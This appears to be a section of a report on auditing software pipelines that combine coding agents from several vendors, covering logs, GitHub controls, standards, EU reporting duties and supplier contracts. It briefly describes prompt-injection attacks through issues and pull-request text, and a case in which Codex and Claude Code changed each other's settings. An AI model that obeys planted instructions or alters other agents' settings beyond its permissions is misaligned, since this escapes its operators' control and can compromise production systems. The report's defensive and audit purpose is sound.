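To investigate an incident that involves four agents, a company needs to combine their logs. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what programs do. The basic unit of these records is a span, a timed record of one step that can link to the step that caused it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents specify field names for model requests, tool calls and token use. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* also include versions for Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure and MCP.

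These conventions are still changing. They moved to their own repository in June 2026, which had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name", according to Greptime's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* (2026). But under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, existing tools should keep using their old version of the conventions by default.

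A company might therefore receive the old field from A's client and the new one from B's. A search for one name would miss the records that use the other. The company can convert both to a single name when it collects the logs, and keep the originals in case the conversion loses information.

The logs also need to cover handovers. If A writes a file and D reads it an hour later, neither client will necessarily connect the two steps. The steps can be matched if both sides record the commit, the file's hash and the session identifier. No agent should be able to edit or delete these logs.

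### GitHub's controls for several vendors' agents

Companies can use GitHub's central AI Controls page to manage Copilot's own agents and the versions of Claude and Codex that run on GitHub. GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* warns that disabling Copilot's cloud agent does not disable Claude or Codex, because each has its own policy. To stop all agents in an emergency, an administrator has to change every policy.

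| Activity | What GitHub controls | What GitHub records |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's agents on GitHub | Availability, models, some tools | Audit events and sessions |
| Claude and Codex on GitHub | Availability, under separate policies | Audit events and sessions |
| Copilot in an editor or terminal | Some permissions, through managed settings | Prompts and tool calls, if the customer can use streaming and enables it |
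| Claude Code or Gemini CLI run directly by a developer | Rules for the repository only | The resulting pushes and pull requests |
| D's commands in another company's cloud | Nothing after GitHub hands over the work | Nothing, so the company needs the cloud provider's log |

GitHub's audit log goes back 180 days. *Audit log events for agents* lists four key fields: the action, whether an agent performed it, the agent's session and the person who started that session. None of these fields records the model, so the log may not show which actions followed a model update.

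Audit events also leave out most of what happened in a session. In July 2026, GitHub began a preview that streams prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot's clients to a company's own systems, according to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). It is available only to certain enterprise customers, including those that manage their employees' GitHub accounts. GitHub truncates any request or response that makes a record larger than one megabyte, so the end of a long one may be missing.

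In November, GitHub also began letting such companies send this activity to Agent 365. KBY Technologies points out that prompts may contain customer data or credentials, so a company should decide who can read them before turning the feature on. Yang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for multi-agent systems in general. A central monitor can follow an attack across several agents, but it concentrates sensitive data and control in one place.

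GitHub's list of approved MCP servers also has gaps. According to GitHub, the list checks only the server's name, users can bypass it, and it does not apply to the cloud agent. GitHub therefore recommends human review of the configuration files as the main control in most cases.

GitHub runs some of the same security checks on every vendor's agent, including Claude, Codex and Copilot. It examines their code with a secret scanner, a check for vulnerable packages and CodeQL. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) reports that these checks had prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" in Copilot's work since October 2025. GitHub does not say how many changes it scanned, how many warnings were false or how many problems a company's existing tests would have caught. The figure also dates from before GitHub extended the checks to other vendors'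 agents.

There is even less evidence for the other controls. Chen and colleagues measured how permission modes change what agents can do, and Zhu and colleagues showed that a tool requiring signed approval blocked unauthorised actions. No published study appears to measure how much inventories, separate identities, signed build records or common logs reduce incidents in mixed toolchains. The case for them rests on how past attacks worked and how hard it is to investigate an incident without them.

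### The case for a single vendor

A company could avoid much of this work by buying all four agents from one vendor. It would have one set of permissions to learn, one log format and one source of security updates. Cross-agent attacks such as Kaplan's would probably be harder too.

moizxsec, in *A Nine-Agent Bedrock Security Pipeline for Every Pull Request*, describes a working example. Nine agents, all using Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, help to review each change to a healthcare company's software. One of them tries to disprove the others' findings, and it discards about half. An ordinary Python program then decides whether the change passes. Other fixed checks restore any serious finding that the agent discarded, and the change fails if all the reviewing agents crash.

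One of these checks caught an attempt to influence the agents through a pull request's description. The account gives no detection rates, but it shows that even a pipeline with one model provider needs controls outside the model.

Using one vendor also does not change the diagram of indirect authority. If A and D are both Claude agents, A can still write a deployment file that D runs. The Google project takeover happened in a system where Google supplied nearly everything except the build pipeline.

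Relying on one vendor brings other risks. One flaw in its client or models can affect the authoring, review and deployment agents together. The vendor may also raise its prices, change its data terms or retire a product. When Google decided not to fix Plugin4Shell in Gemini CLI, companies that used only that client had no patched alternative.

A company may also want to switch because another product has become better. Scott Gainous, an engineering executive at the hiring software company Hireology, told TechTarget that the company had paused Copilot after seeing benchmark results for Claude Code, but that GitHub's new features might persuade it to return. Switching would be harder for a company that kept all its approval rules and logs inside one vendor's product.

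No study has compared security incidents at companies that use one vendor with those at similar companies that use several. A small team that cannot keep several vendors' settings up to date is probably safer with one. It can still keep its repository rules, build records and logs outside the vendor's product, and regularly test a second agent on a low-risk project. If the first vendor has an outage or an unpatched flaw, the team can switch without setting up permissions during the emergency.

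A larger company with staff to maintain several products can approve more than one vendor, but each agent should have its own task and only the access it needs. A company that manages Claude, Codex and Copilot through GitHub still relies on GitHub for its code, approval rules and many of its logs. Storing copies of the code and logs elsewhere would let it investigate a problem even if it lost access to GitHub.

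## Standards, laws and supplier duties

A company can set its own repository rules and keep its own build records and logs, but it cannot inspect a provider's servers or see how the provider tested a model. To get that evidence, it needs a law, a standard or a contract. Four texts matter most for mixed toolchains in December 2026, and only one of them, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, imposes legal duties.

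| Text | Status | Whom it binds | Does it cover agents from different suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Published December 2025 | Nobody, unless a contract adopts it | Partly, as outside components and other agents |
| NIST control overlays | In development, with no multi-agent draft | Nobody yet | Not yet known |
| Joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies | Published May 2026 | Nobody | Partly, as third-party components |
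| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | In force since September 2026 | Manufacturers selling in the EU and some open-source organisations | No, each manufacturer reports on its own product |

### Controls an auditor can quote

OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December with help from more than 100 experts. Several of the ten risks match attacks on mixed toolchains. "Agent Goal Hijack" covers hidden instructions like those in PromptPwnd, and "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" covers altered plugins and packages.

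*Agentic Security*, by the list's co-leader, Sotiropoulos (2026), gives a rule that an auditor could apply directly: "Don't trust prompt instructions, metadata, or artefacts from users or other agents." In the example pipeline, B's reviewer should therefore treat A's pull-request text as untrusted, even though both agents work for the same company. Sotiropoulos also recommends signing messages between agents, which would show that the text came from A but not whether someone had hijacked A first.

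The evidence behind the list is uneven. The launch statement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), cites a real incident or demonstrated attack for six of the ten risks, but none for insecure communication between agents or cascading failures, the two risks that depend most on having several agents. OWASP has since collected more cases in a separate report on agent security. Coding agents make up 28 of the 53 projects tracked in that report, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

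The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations that build, sell or operate agents. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May as joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance treats other agents as third-party components that a company should verify and list in a registry. But some of its controls are poorly suited to pipelines that combine agents from several providers.

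One control is to "prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges". A company could follow this rule and still be exposed to Kaplan's attack, in which Codex and Claude Code changed each other's settings. An auditor should extend the rule to forbid agents from changing any agent's settings.

Another control is "unified audit logs for all inter-agent interactions". The agencies direct this mainly at developers and vendors, but no vendor in the example sees what all four agents do, so the customer has to combine the logs.

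The agencies also recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person approve high-stakes ones as well as the agents. They set no test for whether the approving agents make the same mistakes, though Song's results suggest that agents often do.

The strictest advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out D's agent, which has credentials for the production servers. A company that uses such an agent anyway should record who accepted the risk and why.

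NIST, the US standards institute, maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must follow and many companies adopt voluntarily. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as "fully-specified sets of cybersecurity controls, control enhancements, and supplemental guidance". In August 2025, NIST proposed separate overlays for single agents and for multi-agent systems.

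According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the multi-agent overlay was still only a proposed use case on 20 October 2026. NIST had released an outline only for predictive AI. It renamed the project that day because an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In February 2026, NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage voluntary industry standards. For now, auditors have no NIST controls written for multi-agent systems to cite, although the general SP 800-53 catalogue already covers least privilege and audit records.

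To decide whom to ask for a control, an auditor can start from Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They divide deployments into three tiers:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules.
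- **Open environments:** agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

The example pipeline belongs mostly in the first tier, because the tiers depend on who governs the agents, not who built them, and one company deploys all four. That company can switch off A's agent, but only provider A can change the model behind it or search its own servers. If strangers' agents file issues in the public repository, part of the pipeline also belongs in the third tier.

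### The EU's reporting duties

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software on sale in the EU that connects to a device or network. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The central reporting duty, quoted in Brombach's *CRA Reporting* (2026), is that a manufacturer "shall notify any actively exploited vulnerability contained in the product" once it becomes aware of it. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

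ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these deadlines:

- **24 hours** after becoming aware: an early warning.
- **72 hours** after becoming aware: general information and an initial assessment.
- **Final report:** for a vulnerability, within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available; for a severe incident, within a month of the 72-hour notification.

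Manufacturers file the reports on a single platform, which was running by mid-September, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). The reports go to national cybersecurity teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Customers do not receive them, but the Act separately requires manufacturers to inform affected users.

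The reporting duty applies to products that were already on the market and continues after a manufacturer stops supporting them, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. If attackers exploited Plugin4Shell in the retired Gemini CLI and Google learned of it, Google would probably have to report the attacks, but the reporting duty would not require it to repair the client.

The Act has two large gaps for mixed toolchains. First, the duty to report a vulnerability begins only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. Comment and Control and Plugin4Shell were researchers' demonstrations, so similar findings today would not trigger the duty, and the Act does not end the practice of fixing such flaws without a public notice. A compromise like LiteLLM's, however, would probably count as a severe incident because it put malicious code into a released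 product.

Second, the Act deals with vulnerabilities in individual products. When Codex writes a harmful setting and Claude Code follows it, OpenAI and Anthropic could each argue that the flaw is in the other's product. A customer that suffers such an attack should report it to both vendors at once, so neither can later say it was unaware.

A customer that sells the software its agents help to build can have reporting duties too, because it is a manufacturer under the Act. The early warning does not require knowing which agent wrote the faulty code, but a company without linked logs may still not know this by the time the 72-hour assessment is due.

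### How much the frameworks cover

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty wrote *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (March 2026) in response to a NIST request for information. The paper compares 16 security frameworks, including OWASP's agent project and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It lists 193 threats in nine categories, such as memory poisoning and misplaced trust between agents, and scores each framework against every threat on a three-point scale.

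OWASP's agent project had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%, and did best on system design. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office did best on development and operation. Across all frameworks, coverage was weakest for non-determinism, with an average score of 1.231, and data leakage, with 1.340. Both were below the average of at least 2 that Nguyen and colleagues expected. They also found five threats that no framework covered.

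Non-determinism means that an agent may act differently when it receives the same input twice. This matters to auditors because a pipeline that passes a test once may fail it the next time. A supplier's test report should therefore state how many times the supplier ran each test and how many of those runs failed.

OWASP's 65.3% seems to conflict with the study's conclusion that no framework covers a majority of any category. Both can be true if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, just below the expected 2, and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%.

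The list of threats is also poorly supported. A generative AI model proposed about 1,700 candidate threats from a description of multi-agent systems, and one professional with an Nvidia certification did the first expert review. The scores measure whether a framework mentions a threat, not whether following the framework prevents attacks. None of the nine categories is about agents from different suppliers, so a high score would not show that a framework suits a pipeline that combines them.

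### What providers promise in their contracts

A supplier can accept a duty by contract even if no standard binds it. The standard business terms and policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published in 2025 provide a baseline for such duties.

| Subject | Published terms in 2025 | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Google Cloud promised 12 months before discontinuing a service, unless it offered a similar replacement. OpenAI posted shutdown dates on a public page. | Smaller changes that alter how a model behaves |
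| Logs | Anthropic and OpenAI normally deleted prompts and replies sent through their APIs within 30 days, with exceptions. | Attacks that the customer discovers later |
| Incidents | All three promised to report certain breaches of the data they held without undue delay. | An agent that leaks a key from the customer's own pipeline |
| Liability | All three generally capped it at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. | Losses far larger than the fees |

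Providers revise these terms and negotiate different ones with large customers, so an auditor should check the contract that the company signed.

The liability cap matters most when an agent can change production systems. Suppose the company pays each of its four providers $20,000 a year. Provider A's agent writes a faulty clean-up script, provider D's agent runs it, and the lost database costs the company $500,000. Even if A and D each paid up to their $20,000 cap, the company would recover $40,000, or 8% of its loss. It might recover nothing, since each provider could blame the other's agent, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms left customers responsible for checking outputs before relying on them.

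A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for more specific terms. The supplier could agree to keep a dated model version unchanged until its retirement and to warn customers within 24 hours of a known attack on its agent client, even if the flaw has no CVE number. It could also keep session records for 180 days, to match GitHub's audit log. Longer retention leaves more private code on the supplier's servers, so the customer may prefer to export the records and store them itself.

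Smaller customers usually have to accept the standard terms. They can compensate by giving the agent less access, so that they could absorb the worst loss.

### Losing a provider at short notice

A notice period does not help a customer that has to stop using a supplier immediately. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop two limits on the military's use of its models. The Department of War and some other agencies had six months to phase it out, but the rest had to stop at once. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order a month later, so agencies that had already switched had to decide whether to switch back.

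An order like this also makes much of a customer's earlier testing out of date. Four agents form six pairs, so a customer that replaces A's agent has to test the new agent alone and then repeat the tests for the three pairs that included A. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, review by Codex improved Codex's drafts but made Claude's worse, so a good result for one pair is weak evidence about another. The customer also has to retrain any detector trained on the old model's sessions.

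A company that has to stop using Anthropic's models could lose two or three tools, because Amazon Q uses Claude models and Cursor can run on them. The company's inventory of agents should show which tools would be affected.

Some security evidence remains valid when a company replaces an agent. Branch protection, signed build records, deletion delays and separate backups do not depend on the model. The diagram of indirect authority needs only a partial update if the new agent receives exactly the same permissions. A company under time pressure can therefore start the new agent with read access only, rerun the attacks it used to test the old one, and grant write access after the new agent passes.

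### Evidence for the example pipeline

An auditor who examines the four-provider pipeline could ask seven questions. The customer can answer part of each one by itself.

| Question | What the customer can produce | What only a supplier can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents made the change? | Inventory of clients, settings, credentials and owners; session identifiers saved with commits | The exact model version behind each session, and the dates of any updates |
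| Can a stranger's text reach production? | Diagram of indirect authority; results of harmless test instructions planted in issues | Injection test results for that model and client, with the number of runs; flaws fixed without a public notice |
| Did someone independent approve the change? | Repository rules; an approval tied to the final commit; B's miss rate on A's flaws | Whether B's product used the same model as A's at the time |
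| Did D install the approved program? | Signed build record and the result of D's hash check | Proof that the build service protects its signing key |
| Did a gateway alter any commands? | Gateway settings, client logs and the results of policy checks | Signed replies from the model provider, which no major provider is known to offer |
| What could D's credentials do? | List of roles, approved plans, the cloud account's log and a recent trial restore | Complete documentation of what each token permits and where the backups are |
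| Could the company replace a provider? | Results from a practice switch, including repeated pair tests | Retirement dates and a usable export of logs and settings |

The company should request the items in the third column before it signs a contract, when the supplier has the most reason to cooperate. If a supplier refuses, the auditor should record a gap rather than accept a general security certificate as a substitute. The company can then decide whether another control makes up for the gap. For example, if provider D will not disclose model updates, the company can rerun a fixed set of deployment tests every week and require a person to approve each plan.

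Each supplier sees only its own side of the handovers between agents, so none can provide evidence about them and the customer has to test them. The customer can plant a harmless instruction in an issue, such as a request to add a certain word to a deployment file, and follow it through agents A, B, C and D. The record should show which agents repeated the instruction, which check stopped it, and which versions were running that day.
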